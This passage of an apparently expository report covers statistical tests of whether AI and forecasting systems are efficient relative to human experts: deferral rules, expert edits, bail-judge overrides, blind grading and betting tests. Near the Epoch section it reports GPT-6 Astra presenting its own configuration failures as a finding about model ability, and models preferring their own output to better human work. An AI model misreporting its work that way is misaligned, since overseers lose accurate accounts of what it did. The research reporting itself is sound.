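Whether a successful residual model refutes a claim of efficiency depends on which tools the human experts may use. If the experts are a team of analysts with past outcomes and statistical software, a residual model is their method of prediction, and its success shows that the system is not efficient relative to them. The same result doesn't refute a claim about doctors using their own judgment. Yuan and colleagues' model, which used no human judgments about the questions, shows that single GPT-5.1 forecasts are not efficient relative to a research team with a year of outcomes and the means to train a model. It doesn't show whether a forecaster who read GPT-5.1's reasoning would have noticed the same errors.

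To isolate the human contribution, the analyst can train the model with and without the experts' notes and compare both versions on the same held-out cases. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) made a similar comparison with forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, uncorrected | 0.146 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 |
| After a calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 |
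| After a calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 |
| The human forecasts themselves | 0.061 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on human forecasts. But the humans were far more accurate than any corrected version of the model, so they must have known a lot that the calibrator did not capture. A small gain from adding human data to a residual model is therefore weak evidence that the humans had little to offer.

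Notes raise a further difficulty. Suppose nurses write longer notes about patients who worry them, and the residual model learns that a long note means the risk score is too low. No nurse predicted the error, and the analyst knew nothing about the patients, but the nurses' notes and the analyst's model together were enough to predict it. So the system is not efficient relative to the nurses and the analyst working together.

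### Learning to defer

A residual model changes the forecast. A deferral rule leaves both answers as they are and chooses between them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called the problem "learning to defer". In their setup, an automated model either answers or passes the case to a human, who may have information that the model lacks. Let *s* be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers. Training minimises the loss of the pair:

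Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss].

The best rule is to defer to the human whenever their expected loss is lower than the model's, given what is known before consulting them. If answers are either right or wrong, this means deferring whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model.

Older methods, known as rejection learning, let a model pass for a fixed penalty whenever its confidence was low. Madras and colleagues explain why this can go wrong with the example of a skin cancer detection model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. It should pass on another diagnosis that the doctor is excellent at, even when its confidence is fairly high.

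Training such a rule is awkward because *s* is either 0 or 1, so a small change in the rule usually leaves the loss unchanged and doesn't show the training algorithm which direction would reduce it. Madras and colleagues replaced *s* with a probability of deferring and minimised the expected loss, using a smooth approximation to the yes-or-no choice. The finished rule defers when the probability exceeds one half. They tested it with partly artificial data on decision-makers, so their gains show that the method can work, but not how much real experts would add.

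Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned deferral into an extra answer. A classifier that chooses between "benign" and "malignant" gets a third option, "defer". For each training case, the loss is

−ln(probability on the correct answer) − ln(probability on "defer") if the expert was right,

and only the first term if the expert was wrong. With enough data, the classifier learns to give each diagnosis a score proportional to its probability, and "defer" a score proportional to the chance that the expert is right. Choosing the highest score is then the best rule. The method needs only a sample of the expert's past decisions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes how to include a charge for the expert's time, so that the rule defers only when the expected benefit exceeds the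 cost.

To test an existing system, an analyst can leave it alone and train only the rule:

1. Ask the experts to judge a broad sample of cases, including ones on which the system seems sure. If experts see only the cases that the system passes on, nobody can tell whether they would have done better on the rest.
2. For each earlier case, calculate how much better the expert did: (Y − A)² − (Y − H)², where H is the expert's forecast.
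3. Train a model to predict this difference from information available before anyone consults the expert.
4. On later cases, use the expert's forecast wherever the model predicts a positive difference, and compare the Brier score with the system's alone.

By the same proof as before, an efficient system is at least as accurate as the expert on every group of cases that people can identify beforehand. So if the deferral rule reliably beats the system alone on held-out cases, the system is not efficient relative to an expert and an analyst together. Unlike tests in which humans choose when to step in, this test leaves that choice to the rule.

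### False gains from choosing groups afterwards

An analyst who chooses when to defer after seeing the outcomes can make deferral seem useful when it is harmful. Suppose that on each of 20 topics the system is right 85% of the time and the expert 80%, with independent errors. With 50 cases per topic, the expert will score higher on about four topics by chance. If the analyst defers on exactly those topics and measures the result on the same cases, accuracy will appear to rise by about 1.2 percentage points. On new cases, the same rule will lower accuracy by about 1.1 points, because the expert is less accurate than the system on every topic.

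The illusory gain from a deferral rule grows as the groups of cases get smaller. In the earlier study of management research pitches, always siding with whoever turned out to be right is equivalent to a deferral rule with one case in each group.

The same problem affects calibration tests that focus on the worst range of probabilities. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes 178 Polymarket contracts sorted into ten ranges by price. In the range from 20% to 30%, only 12% of the 33 contracts paid out, which is 1.7 standard errors below the 25% implied by the prices. Even if every range were perfectly calibrated, there would be a nearly 60% chance that at least one of the ten would be that far off in either direction.

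Testing on later cases exposes these false gains, and analysts can limit them by relying less on estimates from small groups. Tiwari and colleagues estimated separate weights for each source of forecasts, then averaged them with the weights for all sources together. For a source with *n* resolved questions, its own estimate made up n/(n + 50) of the average, which is half for a source with 50 questions and a sixth for a source with ten.

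### When deferral misses exploitable error

Deferring to a human can fail to improve a system even when the human's answers help predict the system's errors. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and always gives its answer a 90% probability. A human is right on 80% of them. Their mistakes are independent, and nothing known beforehand shows which questions either is more likely to get wrong. On every question, the system is more likely than the human to be right, so the best rule is never to defer, and the Brier score stays at 0.090.

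Now suppose the analyst checks whether the two agree.

| | Share of questions | System is right | Best probability for the system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 74% | 0.72/0.74 | 97.3% |
| They disagree | 26% | 0.18/0.26 | 69.2% |

The system's 90% is too low when the human agrees and too high when the human disagrees. Using the probabilities in the table lowers the Brier score to

0.74 × 0.973 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.692 × 0.308 ≈ 0.075.

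The human's answers therefore explain about 17% of the residual variation. When the human and the system disagree, the system is still more likely to be right, so even a deferral rule that used both answers would be no more accurate than the system alone. But a bank that lends only when it is at least 80% sure of repayment would want to know when they disagree.

An analyst who finds no gain from deferral should therefore also train a residual model that includes the human's answer. This model requires the human to answer every question, whereas a deferral rule needs the human only for the questions it defers to them.

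### Deferral with language models

Researchers are still developing the theory. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), for example, cites a framework for allocating questions between language models and other experts. But no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much a language model gains, on held-out cases, from a learned rule that defers to human experts.

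The closest results concern choices between machine forecasts. In one AIA Forecaster experiment, a language model read ten forecasts of each question and picked the one it thought best. Its picks had a Brier score of 0.1191, no better than choosing at random, while a plain average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140. The supervisor agent did better, scoring 0.1125. It could search for more information, and its forecast replaced the average only when it declared high confidence. This is a simple deferral rule, but it relied on the supervisor's stated confidence and was not trained on outcomes to determine when to trust the supervisor.

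Relying on the model's stated confidence would have failed badly on the open conjectures. That confidence was at least 50% on all 87 problems, but the model solved only 9. If human specialists could settle 30% of the problems, a rule that compared the two figures would have sent none of them to a specialist. Stated confidence was still somewhat informative, since the model solved 6 of the 26 problems it rated at 70% or above and only 3 of the other 61. A rule trained on those outcomes could use stated confidence as a feature without treating it as the actual probability of success.

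## Letting experts edit or override the system's outputs

Many organisations let staff change an AI system's outputs before using them. If an organisation records the original output, the changed version and the outcome, an analyst can compare the accuracy of the two versions on the same cases. If the changed versions are reliably more accurate, the system is not efficient relative to the staff who changed them. If the changed versions are less accurate, the system may still not be efficient, because staff can know something useful and apply it badly.

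### Scoring an edit

The log should keep every system forecast as the expert saw it, including the ones the expert didn't change. If the software overwrites the original forecast, the analyst can't compare it with the expert's version. The log should also record when the expert made each change, so that the analyst can compare the edited forecast with one the system made at the same time.

Let *d* be the edit (the changed forecast minus the original) and *r* the residual of the original forecast. The edit lowers the squared error by

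r² − (r − d)² = 2dr − d².

If an expert adds d to the system's estimate, and the true value minus the original estimate is r, the edit reduces the squared error by 2dr − d². The edit therefore helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of r. Over many cases, the average reduction is 2E[dr] − E[d²]. If the system is efficient relative to the experts, E[dr] is zero, and their edits raise the average squared error by E[d²].

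For the overreacting experts in the running example, E[dr] is positive. Their edits make the Brier score worse, but edits a third as large would improve it.

| E[dr] | Effect of the edits | What it suggests about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with modest edits | They help | Not efficient relative to these experts |
| Positive, with edits that are too large | They do harm | Not efficient, since smaller edits would help |
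| Zero | They do harm, by E[d²] | No evidence against efficiency |
| Negative | They do harm, by more than E[d²] | Not efficient, since edits in the opposite direction would help |

An analyst who checks only whether the edits improved the score will miss errors that the experts noticed but overcorrected. Finding these errors requires testing whether a smaller edit would have improved the score. An override from "yes" to "no" can't be made smaller, so it helps to ask the expert for a probability as well.

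### Company demand forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) used this design on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software forecast the demand for each product, and the companies' planners adjusted some of the forecasts. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

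*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working-paper version of the study, gives more detail, though its figures may differ slightly from the final ones. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly and adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted 8% of forecasts for one group of products and 14% for another. In the table, a small adjustment is one below the median size for its company and direction, and errors are percentages of actual sales.

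| Adjustments | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction | Mean error before and after | Median error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

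The downward adjustments helped at both kinds of company, so the software was not efficient relative to the planners. The planners had information the software lacked, such as plans for promotions, and they met to discuss it before changing anything.

The manufacturers' upward adjustments increased the mean error but reduced the median error, probably because the typical adjustment helped a little and a minority overshot badly. Analysts should choose the measure beforehand, because someone who chooses after seeing both results can conclude either that the adjustments helped or that they hurt.

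These upward adjustments also show that harmful edits can contain useful information. The forecasts were 5.7% too low on average before the planners changed them and 29.6% too high afterwards. The planners had picked out forecasts that needed to go up, but raised them much too far. Keeping only about a sixth of each adjustment would have brought the average percentage error close to zero.

At the retailer, about half the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, and the average error doubled. These results don't show that the retailer should trust its software, because the software was less accurate than assuming that sales would be the same as the week before, even on the forecasts that planners left alone. Anyone with last week's sales figures could probably have improved on the software's forecasts, although the latest figures were still provisional when the planners met.

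Fildes and colleagues attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism, but two other things may have contributed. Percentage errors penalise high forecasts more heavily, because a forecast can be 200% too high but never more than 100% too low. Cutting a forecast can also reduce sales by causing the shop to run out of stock, which makes the cut look accurate.

The software extrapolated from past sales using simple formulas, so the study is useful mainly for its method. It doesn't show how much planners could add to a current AI system that can read the promotion plans itself.

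### Randomly assigning the right to override

To measure the effect of letting staff edit the system's outputs, an organisation can randomly choose cases in which they must use the output unchanged, and compare the results with those from cases in which they may edit it. An edit log alone can't establish what would have happened without editing. It misses, for example, that a doctor's change to a risk score led to a treatment that altered the outcome.

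The drawback is that this design compares different cases, so luck has a much larger effect. Suppose experts correctly move the forecasts in the running example from 70% to 80% or 60%. With 1,000 cases and a log of both versions, the improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. If experts may edit only a random half of the cases, and the analyst compares the two halves, the same improvement is less than one standard error from zero. The second design would need about 17 times as many cases to be equally precise. An organisation should therefore still record the original forecast whenever experts may edit, so that it can make both comparisons.

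Field experiments can also show where human involvement helps. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by Revilla and others, who compared levels of human involvement in retail demand forecasts. Automated forecasts did best in the short term and when demand was very uncertain, while human involvement improved accuracy over longer periods in more stable conditions. The paper also describes a study of a bakery, where AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but lowered total sales. An organisation may therefore care about more than forecast accuracy, but a test of epistemic efficiency should still measure accuracy.

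### When a decision hides the outcome

Overrides are harder to judge when the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, the defendant cannot miss court, and nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. It also arises when a bank turns down a loan or a company rejects a job applicant.

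Looking only at the defendants whom judges released can make the algorithm appear to do better than it would have if it had decided whom to release, because the judges may have detained the riskiest people at each risk score.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this problem in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The researchers counted a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended as misconduct.

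The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on the missing outcomes. It is 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well and 0% if every one would have committed misconduct.

To narrow this range, the researchers used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Some judges are more lenient than others. A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate of the whole group, and because each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, the rate would apply to the other judges' defendants too. Few judges release everyone, so the researchers estimated what would happen if one did:

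1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct is 12% among judges who release 80% of the group and 13% among those who release 90%, the estimate for the whole group is 14%.
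4. Repeat this for other risk scores, to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate is important because judges can override an algorithm without disagreeing with its predictions. A judge who prefers to detain more people can follow the algorithm's ranking but use a lower cut-off for detention. If the algorithm released the same share of people, its misconduct rate would equal the judge's, so the comparison would correctly show no difference in predictive skill.

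The method depends on the line continuing in the same way up to 100%. Angelova and colleagues tried several alternatives, including one that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. Their main findings changed little.

### The judges who did better than the algorithm

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

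If the judges really did worse than chance, a decision to detain would have been a sign that the defendant was safer than the risk score suggested. The algorithm's errors would then have been predictable from the judges' decisions, even though those decisions made outcomes worse. The estimated misconduct rate is 14.7% for all defendants and 15.9% for the 83% who went free, which implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. This estimate is very rough. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate among detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

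The 10% of judges who did better are a stronger reason to doubt that the algorithm was efficient, but the true share may be smaller. The 90% estimate has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the data are compatible with anything from none to about a fifth of judges beating the algorithm. The researchers also found that judges who did relatively well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This shows that judges differ in skill, but not that any of them beat the algorithm, since they could differ just as consistently if all of them did worse.

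The researchers then compared a "high-skill" group of judges with the rest. This group was defined broadly. It included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so even a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would count as high-skill.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. To find out whether the judges used information the algorithm lacked, the researchers built a model that predicted their release decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the other information they used probably helped them. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that whatever else they used was mostly noise.

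In a survey, the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when they set bail, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Most judges decided before the hearing, based on a report that included details the algorithm ignored, such as a full description of the charges. A current AI system could read the whole report, so even the best judges might have less to add.

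Experts can also consider the consequences for themselves when deciding whether to override a system. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed one is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends. An expert who never overrides the system may therefore still see its errors. Testers can ask experts to record a private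 probability before each decision, to separate what they believe from how cautious they are.

### When people use good information badly

Other studies suggest that people often do badly at combining their own judgment with a system's. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and others, which Angelova and colleagues summarise, algorithmic predictions did not make professional radiologists more likely to reach a correct decision on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone among the work in which people with access to a capable model did worse than the model alone. The AI systems in both studies are now out of date, but people still find it difficult to weigh two opinions.

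We should expect such results if people give their own opinion too much weight, even when it contains useful information. As an earlier example showed, a plain average can then be less accurate than the system alone, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the human had nothing to add. Analysts can avoid this mistake by combining the judgments statistically, as described earlier, or by training a rule for when to defer to the human.

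Trials in which experts edit a current model's forecasts are rare. The closest recent study is Ming's pilot, published in July 2026, but its participants were students and other adults from Berkeley, California, rather than experts. They worked in teams of three, with or without a language model, but each person gave their own forecasts. Each team answered ten of the 30 questions, which came from Polymarket. Ming later sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they had used it.

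| Forecasts | People | Brier score × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who checked their own guess against the model | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 3.5 |

The people who checked their own guess against the model did much worse than people without AI, and worse than the 25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest they used the model to confirm their guesses rather than challenge them. But this group had only nine people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.6 to 42.7.

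Because Ming formed the three groups afterwards, their scores don't show that one way of using AI causes better forecasts than another. Comparing teams that had a model with teams that didn't is more informative. People with a model scored about 13.6 on average across all three groups, barely better than the 14.7 of people without one and far worse than the models alone.

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model scored 3.8 (lower is better), ahead of all four models, the best of which scored 4.6. Taken at face value, this suggests that the models were not efficient relative to these nine. The group did slightly worse than the market, which scored 3.5, although Ming describes the group as matching or exceeding it. Anyone who looked up the market price could have scored about as well, and Ming describes no safeguard against this.

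The data may also be unreliable. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible because the score is an average of squares. The scores of the people without AI were typically within about one point of their average, but with only ten questions each, luck alone should have spread them out by several points. Ming presents the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger, preregistered study.

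### Work that has no numerical outcome

AI systems also produce reports, charts and research plans, which no later event will prove right or wrong. To test whether experts can improve this kind of work, an organisation can have people grade it without knowing who produced which version:

1. Save the system's version, then let an expert edit a copy.
2. Write the grading criteria before anyone sees either version.
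3. Give both versions the same formatting and show them in random order to graders who did no editing.
4. Include a third version that the system has revised by itself. If it improves as much as the expert's version does, the improvement didn't need an expert.

The freelance marketplace Upwork used detailed criteria of this kind to test AI agents on 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked the critical ones. Grading against such a list depends less on the grader's taste than asking which version is better.

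The graders should be people, at least for specialised work. RAND, a research organisation, warns that existing methods of grading with language models are biased and can disagree with experts, particularly in scientific fields. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A model that grades edited work might therefore mark down an expert's improvements.

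Epoch's tests show how grading can reveal errors that people can see. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about the same context as a new employee and had one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

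In November, Hong reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees on any task. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much an expert would need to change in a model's output.

In October, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake close to the kind that an efficiency test is meant to detect. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about what the models could do. Someone who checked the settings could have said, before anyone repeated the experiment, that its estimate of the models' abilities was probably too low.

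Other criteria concern taste more than error. Epoch's staff preferred a clean, simple chart by one of their designers to a cluttered one by Fable 5.1, but breaking a house style doesn't make a chart's estimates wrong. Testers who want evidence about epistemic efficiency should score factual and stylistic criteria separately.

Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A set of tasks chosen this way will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do without edits. Epoch also graded unedited work, so the scores show that its staff could find faults, but not how much better the work would have been after they fixed them.

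## Betting against the system

An expert can also bet against a system's forecasts to show that its errors are predictable. The system posts each probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and it must buy or sell at that price. The expert chooses which side to take, how much to stake and when to stay out. Play money is enough. Shafer points out in *Testing by betting* (2021) that the sum at risk can be trivially small, as long as the bettor declares each bet before anyone knows the outcome.

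### The wealth rule

Suppose an expert named Rosa starts with $1. If the forecast is *p* and she buys *n* contracts, she pays *np* dollars and receives *n* dollars if the event happens. Her profit is n(y − p), the number of contracts times the residual. If she sells contracts instead, *n* is negative, and she collects *p* dollars for each one and owes $1 on each if the event happens.

Let Wₜ₋₁ be Rosa's wealth before bet *t*, and let λₜ be the number of contracts she buys for each dollar of it. After the bet she has

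Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(1 + λₜ(yₜ − pₜ)).

A positive λₜ is a bet that the forecast pₜ is too low, and a negative λₜ is a bet that it is too high. Rosa may not stake more money than she has. If λₜ is positive, she loses a share λₜpₜ of her wealth when the event doesn't happen, so λₜ can't exceed 1/pₜ. If λₜ is negative, she loses a share −λₜ(1 − pₜ) when the event does happen, so λₜ can't go below −1/(1 − pₜ). *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), which uses the same rule for a different testing problem, keeps λₜ between −1 and 1, which satisfies both limits for any pₜ.

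| Forecast | λ | Did it happen? | Wealth multiplied by | Rosa's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.4 | Yes | 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.20 | $1.20 |
| 80% | −1.25 | No | 1 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 2.00 | $2.40 |
| 30% | 0 | Yes | 1 | $2.40 |
| 20% | +1.25 | No | 1 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.75 | $1.80 |
| 60% | +0.625 | Yes | 1 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 1.25 | $2.25 |

Rosa more than doubled her money, but nearly all of the gain came from the second bet.

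### Why a twentyfold gain is evidence

If the system is efficient relative to Rosa, the residual averages zero given everything she knew when she chose her stake. Her expected wealth after the bet is therefore Wₜ₋₁(1 + λₜ × 0) = Wₜ₋₁, whatever the stake. Over any number of bets, her expected wealth stays at $1.

Now suppose Rosa plans to stop as soon as she has $20. Her expected final wealth is still $1. Because her wealth never falls below zero, a more than 5% chance of reaching $20 would push that expected value above 0.05 × $20 = $1. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%. In general, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by M is at most 1/M. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The limit on stakes is essential, since a gambler with endless credit could double the stake after every loss and almost always come out ahead.

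The word "ever" means the tester can check Rosa's wealth after every question and stop at any time. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will find too many false effects. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results. With bets, the tester can use one divided by the highest wealth so far as a p-value. Rosa's highest wealth was $2.40, so her p-value is 42%, which is no evidence. Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

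If fifty experts each start with $1, one of them may well reach $20 by luck. The tester can instead split a single dollar among them, two cents each, and require the group to reach $20 together. If 49 break even, the last one has to multiply their two cents by about 950. That is a severe standard for a lone expert, so it may be better to use earlier questions to pick promising bettors and split the whole dollar among them.

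The proof also assumes that the system's price is right given everything the bettor knows at the time. To stop Rosa from profiting just by reading later news, the tester can rerun the system before each bet or have her place all her bets at the start.

### Growth of wealth and the log score

If Rosa knows that an event priced at 70% has an 80% chance, staking everything gives her the highest expected wealth, a gain of 14% per bet. But after ten such bets she has about an 11% chance of having any money left. In 1956 John Kelly proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of the factors add up over many bets, and their average settles down as the number of bets grows. For a bettor whose own probability is *q*, Kelly's rule gives

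λ = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

Wealth is then multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the price were 70% and the true chance 80%, Rosa would risk a third of her money. She followed this rule in the table, using probabilities of 60%, 60%, 40% and 75% for the four questions she bet on.

These factors connect betting to the log score, a common alternative to the Brier score. A forecaster's log loss on a question is −ln of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that if a Kelly bettor starts with $1, their wealth after any number of bets is

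W = exp(system's total log loss − bettor's total log loss).

Reaching $20 therefore means having a total log loss lower than the system's by ln 20, or about 3.

An expert who bets on their own unadjusted probabilities is therefore testing only who is more accurate. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) develops tests of this kind for comparing two forecasters under other scoring rules, and these also let the tester stop at any time. But an expert can be less accurate than a system and still predict its errors, as the earlier comparison of the two standards showed.

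### How a less accurate bettor can profit

In the earlier example, the experts said 100% and 40% when the system said 70% and the true frequencies were 80% and 60%. The experts knew something useful, but they would soon go broke if they bet on those numbers with Kelly's rule. They would stake everything each time they said 100%, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm", and each of those bets would have a one-in-five chance of losing it all.

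They can fix this by staking a third as much. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction *f* of the Kelly amount is equivalent to staking the full amount on a combined estimate, *fq* + (1 − *f*)*p*. When *f* is a third, the experts' forecasts of 100% and 40% become 80% and 60%, which are the true frequencies. The experts' wealth then grows by about 2.4% per question on average, even though their own forecasts are worse than the system's.

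Suppose the system's forecast is *p* and the correct probability is the combined estimate, which differs from *p* by *m*. If *m* is small, the best stake makes wealth grow at a rate of about m²/(2p(1 − p)) per question. An error half as large therefore takes about four times as many bets to detect.

The experts can estimate the right fraction of the Kelly amount from earlier questions, or they can divide the starting dollar equally among ten accounts that bet 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the Kelly amount. The ten accounts together are still a valid test, and they always hold at least a tenth of what the whole dollar would have grown to at the best of those ten fractions.

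Sports bettors face the same problem with a bookmaker who forecasts better than they do. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) proves that, for most common types of markets and betting strategies, a bettor's profits rise as their model's errors become less correlated with the bookmaker's. In its experiments on data from a highly efficient betting market, training models to disagree more with the bookmaker consistently improved profits, and with careful allocation of stakes the total return was positive.

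An organisation can also let the bets change the forecast it uses. Suppose the system starts with 90% of the money and the experts with 10%, and the organisation takes as its forecast the price at which purchases and sales balance. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if both sides follow Kelly's rule, this price is the average of their forecasts weighted by wealth, so the experts gain influence when they win. The total log loss of these prices never exceeds the system's own by more than ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, so the organisation risks very little by giving the experts a small say.

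### Logical induction

Beygelzimer and colleagues' work was a forerunner of a formal theory in which no bettor of a certain kind can exploit a reasoner's probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed this theory for uncertainty about mathematics in *Logical Induction* (2016). For example, a person may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is a 7, because they haven't done the calculation.

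Every day, the reasoner publishes probabilities for mathematical statements, which serve as prices for shares that are worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow process proves theorems over time. A trader is any method that uses the day and the history of prices to decide what to buy and sell. Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning that their calculation time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Their trades must also change smoothly with the prices. Otherwise a statement such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other.

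A trader exploits the prices if their possible gains are unlimited but their possible losses are not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. They would risk 50 cents a day until someone proved the statement, then gain 50 cents a day without end. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices.

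Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader doesn't want to trade. As the days pass, the program combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader doesn't want to trade. Many other good properties follow from meeting this standard. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the program learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

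The logical induction criterion is close to epistemic efficiency, but it compares the system with efficiently computable traders, and a trader beats the system "systematically" only if its profit grows without limit. The criterion guarantees very little over any finite period. A trader may make a large profit for a million days, as long as the profit eventually stops growing. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so no finite record of prices can show whether a system meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take, and they call the algorithm impractical.

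Ville's inequality has the opposite strengths. It applies after any number of bets, but it covers only the people who actually bet.

### Algorithmic offers for homes

Some companies have let the public bet against their estimates with real money. Instant buyers (iBuyers), such as Opendoor, Offerpad and formerly Zillow, use an algorithm to value a home and make a cash offer within hours. Owners can accept offers they think are too high and refuse those they think are too low.

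An algorithm that is right on average can still lose money if sellers know more than it does. Suppose a company offers $300,000 for each of 100 homes that look identical in its data. Half would sell for $320,000 and half for $280,000, and the owners know which they have. Only the owners of the cheaper homes accept, so the company loses $20,000 on every home it buys, although its average error over all 100 is zero. Economists call this adverse selection. *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, attributes the risk to speed, because a company that makes an instant offer can't inspect the home thoroughly and has to rely on what the seller reports.

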